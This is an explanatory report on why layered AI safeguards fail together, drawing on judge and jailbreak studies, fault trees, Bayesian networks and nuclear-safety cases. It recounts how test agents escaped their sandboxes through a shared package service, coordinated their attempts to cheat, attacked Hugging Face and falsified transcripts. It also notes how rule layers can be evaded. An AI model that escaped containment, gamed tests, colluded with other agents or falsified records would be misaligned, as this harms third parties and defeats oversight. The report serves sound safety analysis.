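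The result also depends on which cases are tested. Yang ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of command-line code that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of them. For pairs that included the rule layer, the misses were now only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, although most of the overlap was associated with how hard the code was to judge.

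All these figures come from fixed sets of test cases, not from tests with an attacker who responds to the safeguards. Someone who knows the 174 rules can write an action that matches none of them, and then only has to get past the judge.

### What a layer adds to the others

Developers usually report how accurate a safeguard is on its own. Yang tested whether this accuracy predicts how much the safeguard adds to a stack. For each of the four possible combinations of three judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that got past all three but would be stopped by an extra layer. The table gives the total of the four counts, so the same action can be counted more than once.

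| Extra layer | Miss rate on its own | Extra actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and a typical judge miss about the same share of harmful actions, but adding the rule layer to the stack improved it four times as much as adding a judge. Adding the cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack, because none of the actions that the new rules caught had got past all three judges. Someone who compared the two versions of the rule layer without the judges would have called the new one a clear improvement.

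Adding a different kind of layer may not help if that layer misses too many harmful actions. On one set of 87 harmful actions, mostly in areas that the standard rules don't cover, the rule layer missed 53%, compared with about 6% on the other two sets. Stacks that combined the rules with a judge beat pairs of judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the largest set, but in only one on the set of 87.

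### Actions referred to a human

The layers could also return "review", which refers the action to a human. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and no other layer referred more than 17. The study had no human reviewer, so nobody knows how many of those actions a reviewer would have stopped. Yang calculated every result twice, counting referrals first as catches and then as misses, and five conclusions differed between the two counts.

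| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 stops that get past all three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

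Counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 every time. It made GPT-5.5 look like the most accurate judge and the one whose failures were least linked to the others', but much of the difference came from GPT-5.5 referring more decisions.

Neither way of counting is right for every system, because a human reviewer is another layer with its own miss rate. If reviewers wrongly approved a fifth of the 47 referred actions, for example, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be about 3%.

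Yang also found that in 50 of 112 batches meant for Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 gave the verdicts instead. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a log entry. The switches affected 79% of the harmful actions in one set and 32% in another, so a comparison between the sets was partly a comparison between models.

Miss rates can differ greatly between model versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. The links between failures were steadier. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the judges again failed together, and the rule layer's failures again had no detectable link to theirs.

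### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

Two safeguards can have a high phi even if neither does anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the size of this effect. They put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model, and ran automated attacks based on 100 harmful requests.

Two of the safeguards check the wording of a prompt, and two are probes that read the model's internal activity. Another is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers. The remaining two are an added instruction that encourages refusal and a method that runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority result.

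They measured the safeguards' vulnerability to the same requests, their joint failure on the same prompt, and the miss rate of the assembled stack.

To get a baseline for the first of these quantities, they also attacked the model three times without any safeguard. The attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, mostly the same ones each time, and the average phi between two such runs was 0.62. A safeguard that did nothing would be equivalent to no safeguard, so two such safeguards should also have a phi of about 0.62.

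Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.026, which is small given that the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The safeguards were far from independent, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to weaknesses shared by particular pairs.

Most of the agreement came from how difficult the requests were. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often attacks based on it succeeded against the unprotected model. When they held difficulty constant, the average phi fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty was the only thing the safeguards shared. It predicted a phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. On Llama-2-7b, a model that refuses more readily, holding difficulty constant lowered phi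 by only 34%, so the share that difficulty explains varies with the model the safeguards protect.

Giving all the safeguards the same 800 prompts produced some even higher phi values. The phi between one wording filter and one of the probes was 1.00 because neither blocked any prompts, so it mainly shows that both were inactive. Two other safeguards also blocked few prompts, only 7 and 30.

A safeguard can also block many prompts while adding little protection. On Llama-2, a probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the record of successful attacks was almost the same with the probe as without it (phi was 0.965).

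Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked assembled stacks. Without the guard model, the best of the other six safeguards let through 65% of attacks on its own. Multiplying all six miss rates gives about 14%. A more careful estimate, which counts only the requests that got past all six safeguards when each was tested alone, gives 47%. The assembled stack let through 57%, which is 8 percentage points better than its best member but less than half the 18-point improvement implied by the more careful estimate.

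The full stack of seven let through about 2%, roughly the same as the guard model alone. It also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own, so combining the safeguards had changed how some of them behaved.

On these results, a developer who could keep only one safeguard would choose the guard model, which missed 3% of attacks. But it missed 19% of a second kind of attack, although that attack used only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The other six safeguards all had lower miss rates against the second kind than against the first. A safeguard's miss rate, and any phi calculated from it, therefore depends on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the miss rate also depends on the model being protected.

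The study used small, older models and single prompts rather than long conversations. Another AI model labeled which answers were harmful, and one of the researchers disagreed with many of its labels on difficult answers. When the researcher's labels replaced the AI's wherever both existed, the baseline fell slightly, to 0.59, and every pair without the guard model was below it.

### Seven alignment techniques on paper

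Some failures that matter for AI safety haven't happened yet, so nobody can count them. Dung and Mai reason about them instead. They take seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and ask which of seven conditions might make each one fail.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback, from another AI system in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and from a less capable supervisor in weak-to-strong generalisation. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and the results train a stronger system. Representation engineering finds and changes the activity inside a model associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but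 doesn't pursue goals.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
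| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |

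The three feedback techniques are cheap and easy to use with current models, but they share five weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone is risky. They recommend research into combining debate and representation engineering, because those two share only the weakness in the last row.

This kind of analysis can identify possible common causes before an accident reveals them, and it can guide research towards techniques that might fail in different ways. It can't be used to estimate how often two techniques would fail together. A technique appears in a row if the condition creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, but the table doesn't give the size of that chance or the probability of the condition.

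Techniques that share more weaknesses don't necessarily fail together more often. Suppose two techniques share five weaknesses, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising, and another two share a single weakness with a one-in-ten chance. If each weakness is certain to defeat both techniques when it arises, the first pair fails together from these causes at most 0.5% of the time and the second pair 10% of the time.

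Many of the judgements are also open to dispute. For example, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis highly exploratory. The techniques may not be compatible, because human feedback can be added to a model that already has most of its abilities, whereas debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process.

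### Errors shared between developers

A developer that doesn't trust a second copy of its own model as a judge might buy one from another company. Yang tested this option by adding a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model judged 431 of the harmful actions, and its misses were correlated with those of each of the four other judges, with phi between 0.40 and 0.50 when referrals counted as misses.

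GPT-5.5 and the DeepSeek model, which come from different companies, together provided only 1.26 multiplication-equivalent layers. Pairs of Claude models provided between 1.22 and 1.32. The DeepSeek model and the rule layer provided 1.83, so combining different kinds of safeguard helped far more than combining models from different companies.

The pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model scored 1.34 to 1.44, slightly better than the pairs of two Claude models. Yang doesn't treat this as a benefit of using models from two developers, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an earlier collection with no record of the exact version or settings.

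Yang cites two studies from 2025 that support the same conclusion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found that when models from different companies are both wrong, they agree in most cases. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues found that models are worse at overseeing other models whose errors resemble their own. Kim and colleagues' figure covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it is not a phi and can't be used to work out how often both are wrong.

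Layers can also overlap differently in their false alarms than in their misses. On 246 harmless actions, the DeepSeek model and the rule layer each raised 17 false alarms. They shared 6 of these, compared with about one expected if the layers were independent. Their misses had no detectable link. Yang draws no general conclusion from this because there were only six shared cases.

### Hard cases or a shared weakness

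Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed could establish how much of the linked failure came from cases that are hard for any safeguard and how much from a weakness the layers shared, perhaps because of similar training. The difference matters to developers because a different kind of safeguard should help against a shared weakness but may do little about the hard cases.

Yang's estimate of the share due to difficulty, described earlier, depended heavily on which other layers supplied the difficulty score. If those layers are also language models, the score counts a weakness they all share as difficulty. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered the estimate, but the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges, so the estimate would fall whether the cause was a shared weakness or difficulty.

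A more direct test examined whether the judges were all bad at recognising disguised commands, meaning encoded or indirect ones. If they were, disguised commands should get past two judges at once more often than undisguised commands of similar difficulty. They did so less often, but no pair of judges had more than three joint misses involving disguised commands, so the test could only have detected a strong effect.

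Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty from attacks on the unprotected model rather than from the results of the other safeguards. But they suspected that the model itself was the shared weakness, since all seven safeguards are built around it. Their measure of difficulty may already include that weakness, so holding difficulty constant could remove the effect they were looking for. The safeguards were also tested on the same requests and graded by the same AI, either of which could have increased the agreement between their results.

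They suggest that future work keep the safeguards the same and improve the model's alignment. If the shared model causes the remaining link, phi should fall. Their results for Llama-2 come close to such a test. After allowing for difficulty, phi was 0.187 for Llama-2 and 0.171 for Vicuna. But they had retrained the probes for Llama-2, and attacks on it succeeded so rarely that repeated runs without any safeguard gave phi values from 0.17 to 0.50.

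## When one layer depends on another

The layers of the example stack fail together because the same cases are hard for all of them. Layers can also fail together because of how engineers have connected them. A layer has a functional dependence if it cannot work without another layer or a shared support such as power or logging.

Records of past misses may not reveal such a dependence. Suppose two filters run on the same server. While the server is up, each filter misses 1% of harmful requests, independently of the other. The server is down 0.1% of the time, and requests then go through unchecked. A tester who sends requests only while the server is up will find a phi of about zero and calculate a joint miss rate of 0.01%. Over a whole year, the joint miss rate is 0.11%, eleven times as high.

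Layers can also have correlated failures without functional dependence. The three layers of the example stack share no parts, yet phi is 0.25 for each pair. The distinction affects which remedy will work, because a second server would remove the two filters' dependence but would not make hard cases easier.

### How layers come to depend on each other

The simplest form of dependence is a shared support, such as a power supply, a network, a password or a log. If several monitors read the same log, a fault in that log can make them all fail.

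Some layers act only on what an earlier layer passes to them. An incident team responds to alerts, so it can do nothing about an attack that raises none.

A layer can also change what the next one receives. Suppose a filter blocks half of all disguised requests and deletes the odd-looking text from the rest before a classifier reads them. The classifier may have needed that text to recognise the requests. If it catches 90% of the original requests but only 40% of the cleaned ones, the two layers together miss 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, while the classifier alone would have missed 10%. Cleaning could instead make requests easier to judge.

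Finally, people may take less care because they know other safeguards exist. This form is the hardest to measure, since it depends on what people believe about the stack as well as how it works.

### A reviewer who sees only flagged items

A common arrangement puts a human reviewer behind a classifier. Suppose the reviewer sees only the items the classifier flags and can overrule it. Suppose also that the classifier misses 10% of harmful items and the reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the harmful items that reach review.

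Of 1,000 harmful items, the classifier misses 100, and nobody reviews those. It flags the other 900, and the reviewer wrongly clears 90 of them. So 190 items get through, a joint miss rate of 19%. If both had judged every item and either could have blocked it, the joint miss rate would have been 1%, assuming independent failures.

A harmful item is stopped only if the classifier and the reviewer both get it right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so 19% get through. No value of phi in the formula for two layers could produce 19%, because that formula applies when a single catch is enough, and its result never exceeds the better layer's miss rate, which is 10% here.

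| Arrangement | Harmful items that get through |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone blocks everything it flags | 10% |
| Reviewer sees flagged items and can overrule | 19% |
| The same, but the reviewer never makes a mistake | 10% |
| Reviewer also checks a random tenth of unflagged items | 18.1% |
| Reviewer sees every item, and either can block | 1% |

Developers have good reason to use such a reviewer because it reduces false alarms. If the classifier also flags 5% of harmless items and the reviewer clears nine in ten of those, the share of harmless items blocked falls from 5% to 0.5%. But nearly twice as many harmful items get through, so it is a mistake to list the reviewer as an extra layer against harm when it weakens that protection.

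Checking a random tenth of unflagged items hardly lowers the miss rate, but it gives the developer an estimate of how much the classifier misses. Without that sample, the reviewer's records contain none of the classifier's misses.

Making the classifier more sensitive helps only if the reviewer can cope with the extra work. If the classifier's miss rate falls to 2% and the reviewer is as careful as before, 11.8% of harmful items get through. If the additional flags tire the reviewer so much that she wrongly clears 20% of the harmful items she sees, 21.6% get through, which is more than before the change.

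### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can increase the risks they are supposed to reduce.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards may not improve security. One of the extra guards may be working with the attackers, and a single insider can defeat the whole force. Guards may also shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the job. And an organisation that feels better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

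Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike spare pumps, can affect each other's performance. He added other reasons for concern, such as tired guards on longer shifts and weaker background checks when facilities hire in a hurry. But he showed that Sagan's numerical result depended on an assumption about shirking for which no public data exist.

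In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn used multiplication instead of subtraction, so that each new guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards' failures are otherwise independent.

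| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With subtraction, the force is most effective with two guards and useless with six, whereas adding guards keeps helping if the multiplier is 0.95. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many facilities use large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that a handful of guards would all become useless.

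Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might give them reason to stay. It would also have enough people to assign two to every critical task, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone.

In another reply to Sagan, *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considered redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Because the simulation was built on those hypotheses, it can show that extra guards could backfire but not how much real guards shirk.

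The same arithmetic indicates how much reviewers would have to relax to cancel the benefit of adding more of them. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of harmful cases, and a developer adds two more reviewers. If all three relax and each misses 30%, together they miss 2.7%, assuming their failures are independent. That is 27 times the 0.1% the developer hoped for, but still lower than the 10% missed by one careful reviewer. The three would do worse than that one reviewer only if each missed more than about 46%.

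Bunn proposed collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers test real guard forces. But guards who know a test is under way are less likely to shirk, so these exercises can understate shirking.

### Browns Ferry and Fukushima

On March 22, 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to a foam seal around some cables. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours, and all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems stopped working, along with many of Unit 2's.

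A nuclear plant had several cooling systems so that one could fail without endangering the reactor. But a fire damaged power and control cables for both the safety systems and their backups, as Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The cables ran through the same places, so the systems were less independent than a diagram of the pumps would have suggested. Operators prevented damage to the reactor by improvising.

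Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) drew lessons for the NRC in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*. New fire rules later required plants to keep redundant safety cables at least 20 feet apart or install fire protection between them, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. The rule made cooling systems less dependent on one location without changing the number of systems.

At Fukushima in 2011, the emergency cooling depended on electricity. The plant could get it from the grid, its own emergency supplies or batteries. An earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded the emergency supplies. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, the batteries were designed to last up to eight hours, on the assumption that workers would restore another supply in that time. Restoring one took nine days, and three reactor cores overheated and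 were damaged.

Multiplying the failure rates of the three power supplies would have been wrong for two reasons. The earthquake and its tsunami were a common cause of failure for both main supplies. The batteries lasted only as long as their designers had expected to need them, so their usefulness depended on how quickly someone could repair another layer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test and had not been told to attack Hugging Face.

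OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company and published their own findings. The table combines the two accounts.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation between agents | Failed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. |
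| Isolation from the internet | Failed from July 8. |
| The models' own restraint | Failed. About 700 agents joined the attack. |
| Safeguards used in OpenAI's products | Absent during the test. |
| Security alerts | Raised warnings in June and early July, but tests continued or resumed. |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Focused mainly on internal coding, not on research tests. |

Both kinds of isolation relied on one internal service, which supplied the agents with software packages so that they would not need direct internet access. This service became the agents' main way out of isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it did not keep its users' activity separate. Many research workloads had also shared one password for it.

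OpenAI had a chance to find this dependence. On July 5, its staff discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, removed the shared password from new workloads and blocked the known weak points. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents were using the service to get out again. The repairs closed particular routes but left both kinds of isolation dependent on the same service.

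The decision to measure the models' full abilities was another common cause, because it removed several product safeguards at once. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran one of these safeguards, an automatic reviewer of risky actions, on records of the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. That is encouraging, but the agents had not been trying to get past this reviewer, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against agents that were trying.

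Weak containment during training also helped to weaken the models' restraint before the test began. OpenAI trained the internal model when agents could already exchange messages through the package service and reach the internet. Some agents earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings, and this behaviour increased over one of the training runs. OpenAI thinks similar experience with improvised communication probably made the later misuse of the service more likely.

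The agents also had a shared reason to misbehave. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The lapses of hundreds of agents were therefore far from independent.

Alerts did not help when people failed to act on them. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it, just as the classifier's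 flag in the earlier example helps only if the reviewer upholds it.

Monitoring depends on accurate records too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. According to OpenAI, the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. If they had, one falsified log could have misled every safeguard that relies on it.

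OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But by its own chronology, agents had gained unauthorised internet access in May and taken control of the package service in late June, which makes parts of the incident look less rare. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response or confirm the claims in its report, so the history of the alerts is based largely on OpenAI's own account.

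The documented shared causes lie inside OpenAI, which ran these tests in its own research environment. A testing contractor shared by several developers could explain similar incidents elsewhere, but OpenAI's account does not indicate that one was involved. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said other incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate.

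OpenAI plans to make the layers less dependent on each other. High-risk tests will have one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set for the wider computing cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services so that they can't provide a route around both sets.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers draw dependencies in a fault tree. They start with the outcome they want to avoid and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

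Here is a fault tree for a filter and a monitor that share a server:

```
Harmful action goes through (AND)
├── Filter fails (OR)
│   ├── A: filter misjudges the action
│   └── S: shared server is down
└── Monitor fails (OR)
    ├── B: monitor misjudges the action
    └── S: shared server is down
```

The server appears twice because both layers need it. The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome. One is server failure (S) alone, because it disables both layers. The other is A and B together.

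Suppose A and B each have a probability of 10%, S has a probability of 1%, and the three are independent. The harmful action gets through if the server is down, or if the server is up and both layers misjudge it:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0199, or about 2%.

An analyst who overlooked the repeated event would multiply the layers' 10.9% failure rates and get 1.2%. The error grows as the layers improve. If each misjudges only 1% of actions, the correct answer is 1.01%, but multiplication gives 0.04%.

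The cut sets also show where to spend money. Halving both layers' rates of misjudgement, from 10% to 5%, would reduce the total from 2% to about 1.2%, while a perfectly reliable server would reduce it to 1%.

### Bayesian networks

Fault trees work well for failures that either happen or don't, such as a server outage. They are more awkward for a hard case, which makes a miss more likely but not certain. A Bayesian network can represent both. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes.

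In the example stack, an arrow runs from "hard case" to each of the three layers. Suppose all three also rely on a service that is down 1% of the time, which adds an arrow from "service down" to each layer. The other numbers are unchanged.

| Situation | Share of harmful cases | Each layer's miss rate | All three miss | Contribution to joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service up, ordinary case | 94.05% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
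| Service up, hard case | 4.95% | 90% | 72.9% | 3.61% |
| Service down | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1.00% |

The contributions add up to a joint miss rate of 4.7%, compared with 3.7% when the layers shared no service. The first two rows include the correlation from shared difficulty, and the last row includes the functional dependence.

Analysts can also use the network to infer the likely cause of a failure. If they know only that a harmful case got past all three layers, the probability that the service was down is 1.00 / 4.70, or 21%. The probability that the service was running and the case was hard is 77%, and the probability that it was running and all three layers missed an ordinary case by chance is 2%. Analysts can update these figures with further evidence, such as a service log with no gap.

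A fourth identical layer that relies on the same service would lower the joint miss rate from 4.7% to 4.3%, while a backup that cut the service's outages from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to 3.8%.

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent guards who each relax because the others are vigilant. The probability tables can also grow very fast as causes are added. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

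### Dependence in AI risk models

Researchers have proposed similar models for potential harm from advanced AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available tools and found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. They recommend first mapping the path from hazard to harm, for instance with fault trees, and then estimating probabilities with methods that allow for dependence.

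Another recommended method, besides Bayesian networks, is a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one and specifies how strongly the quantities move together. Analysts can use a copula without specifying what causes what, which is useful if they expect several safeguards to fail together but don't know why. Choosing the right copula is difficult.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

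Treating the steps of an attack as independent then understates the risk, as it did for layers with the same unknown miss rate. If a model is equally likely to give attackers a 90% chance of success at each of three steps or a 10% chance at each, the whole attack has a 36.5% chance of success, not the 12.5% that comes from cubing the 50% average.

The workshop paper compares two proposals. The first breaks a risk into scenarios, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, and uses experts' ranges for the probability of each step. A computer draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm. The second uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger action, such as a pause in deployment. The network makes dependences explicit, but experts have to supply many of its probabilities with little data.

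Multiplying probabilities doesn't require independence if each factor is conditional on the one before. Touzet and colleagues describe a formula of this kind by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), which multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if misuse occurs. The hard part is estimating the conditional probabilities. Experts who give a general probability of harm, without supposing that misuse has already occurred, unknowingly reintroduce the independence assumption.

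Representing every link would require a great deal of evidence. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 inputs have 10 pairwise correlations and 10 inputs have 45. If analysts have to guess the correlations, the extra uncertainty may defeat the purpose of including them. Jackson and colleagues take this as an argument for models with few inputs.

### When the structure itself is a guess

All these methods calculate the consequences of a diagram someone has drawn. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the graph of a Bayesian network is a strong assumption and may be difficult to validate fully. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. No one can check the models against a record of AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

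Missing a dependence between safeguards can matter more than getting an estimate wrong. An analyst who diagrammed OpenAI's isolation of agents from each other and from the internet as two separate safeguards could have estimated each one carefully and still missed that both depended on the same service. More detail in the diagram would have helped only if it included that service.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures. One option is to average their results, weighting each model by its past accuracy, as weather forecasters do. But models of AI catastrophe have no record of predictions to judge them by, and parties who disagree about the structure may not agree on the weights either. Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing how the models rank the available options, since models that give different estimates of a risk may still rank the same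 option as the most effective way to reduce it.

In the example stack, if the layers share no service, a fourth layer lowers the joint miss rate from 3.7% to 3.3%, and a backup service has no effect. If they share a service that is down 1% of the time, the backup is the better choice. Because the choice depends on whether the layers share a service, it is worth finding out. Engineers can switch the service off in a test and see which layers stop working, but they can only do this for services that someone has thought to list.

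## One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and what it misses

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input to a model contributes to the uncertainty in its result. Analysts use it to decide which inputs to measure more carefully and which they can fix at a reasonable value. One-at-a-time analysis is the simplest version, but analysts who apply it to layered safeguards can wrongly conclude that the most dangerous inputs don't matter.

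### The procedure

The analyst starts from a baseline, usually her best estimate of every input, and calculates the result. She moves one input to the low end of its plausible range, then to the high end, and records both results. The difference between them is that input's swing. She returns the input to its baseline value before moving the next one, then ranks all the inputs by their swings.

The analyst often presents the ranking as a tornado diagram, with a horizontal bar for each input and the longest bar at the top. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, point out that a tornado diagram uses only two values per input and so cannot show a curved relationship. A spider diagram can, because it plots the result at several values of each input. If the model is a formula, she can also calculate partial derivatives, which give the effect of a very small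 change in one input.

### Zero swings in the example stack

The joint miss rate of the example stack depends on each layer's miss rates on ordinary cases (q) and hard cases (r) and on the share of hard cases (h):

joint miss rate = (1 − h)q³ + hr³.

Suppose an analyst has tested the layers on ordinary cases and set her baseline for q at 10%. She has seen no sign of hard cases, so she sets h to 0 and r to 10%, the same as q. She thinks q could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, r from 10% to 90% and h from 0% to 5%.

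| What she changes | q | r | h | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0.10% |
| q to its low end | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.01% |
| q to its high end | 15% | 10% | 0% | 0.34% |
| r to its high end | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.10% |
| h to its high end | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.10% |
| r and h together | 10% | 90% | 5% | 3.74% |

Raising h alone puts 5% of cases in the hard group, but the layers catch those cases as often as any others. Raising r alone would make the layers miss almost all hard cases, but there are none to miss. Raising both increases the joint miss rate 37-fold, but one-at-a-time analysis never tests that combination, shown in the last row. The tornado diagram would have a single bar, for q, so the analyst would probably spend her remaining budget on measuring q, the input she already knows best.

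The formula can also be written as q³ + h(r³ − q³). At the baseline, h and the bracket are both zero, so changing only h or only r leaves the second term at zero. The two have an effect only in combination, which statisticians call an interaction. From this baseline, the whole increase of 3.64 percentage points comes from this interaction. The partial derivatives with respect to h and r are also zero there, so computing them would not have revealed the effect to her either.

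Some analysts also report the lowest and highest results from these runs as the uncertainty range. Here that range would be 0.01% to 0.34%. But when all three inputs are at their high ends at once, the joint miss rate is 3.97%, almost twelve times the top of the range.

### Inputs that the model leaves out

An analyst who assumes independence is worse off, because her model multiplies three miss rates and contains neither h nor r. Varying its inputs therefore cannot reveal the problem. Even if she raises all three miss rates to 15% at once, the combined miss rate is only 0.34%.

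More sophisticated methods have the same limit. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) stresses that an analysis doesn't explore assumptions outside the inputs the analyst chose to vary. It also repeats a warning that sensitivity analysis measures how a parameter behaves in the equation, which may differ from how it behaves in nature.

The analyst therefore has to put a possible link into the model before she can test it, even if her best estimate is that no link exists. She could add h and r, a beta factor, or a shared server that might go down. Of these, one-at-a-time analysis would pick up the beta factor, because raising it from zero increases the joint miss rate even when nothing else changes.

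### The choice of baseline

The baseline in this example is a natural one for someone whose tests contained no hard cases, though it may look contrived because it is the one place where both inputs are inactive. Moving the baseline helps only partly. This table gives the lowest and highest joint miss rates for each input, with the same ranges as before and q at 10% in every baseline.

| Input moved | Baseline h = 0%, r = 10% | Baseline h = 2.5%, r = 50% | Baseline h = 5%, r = 90% |
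|---|---|---|---|
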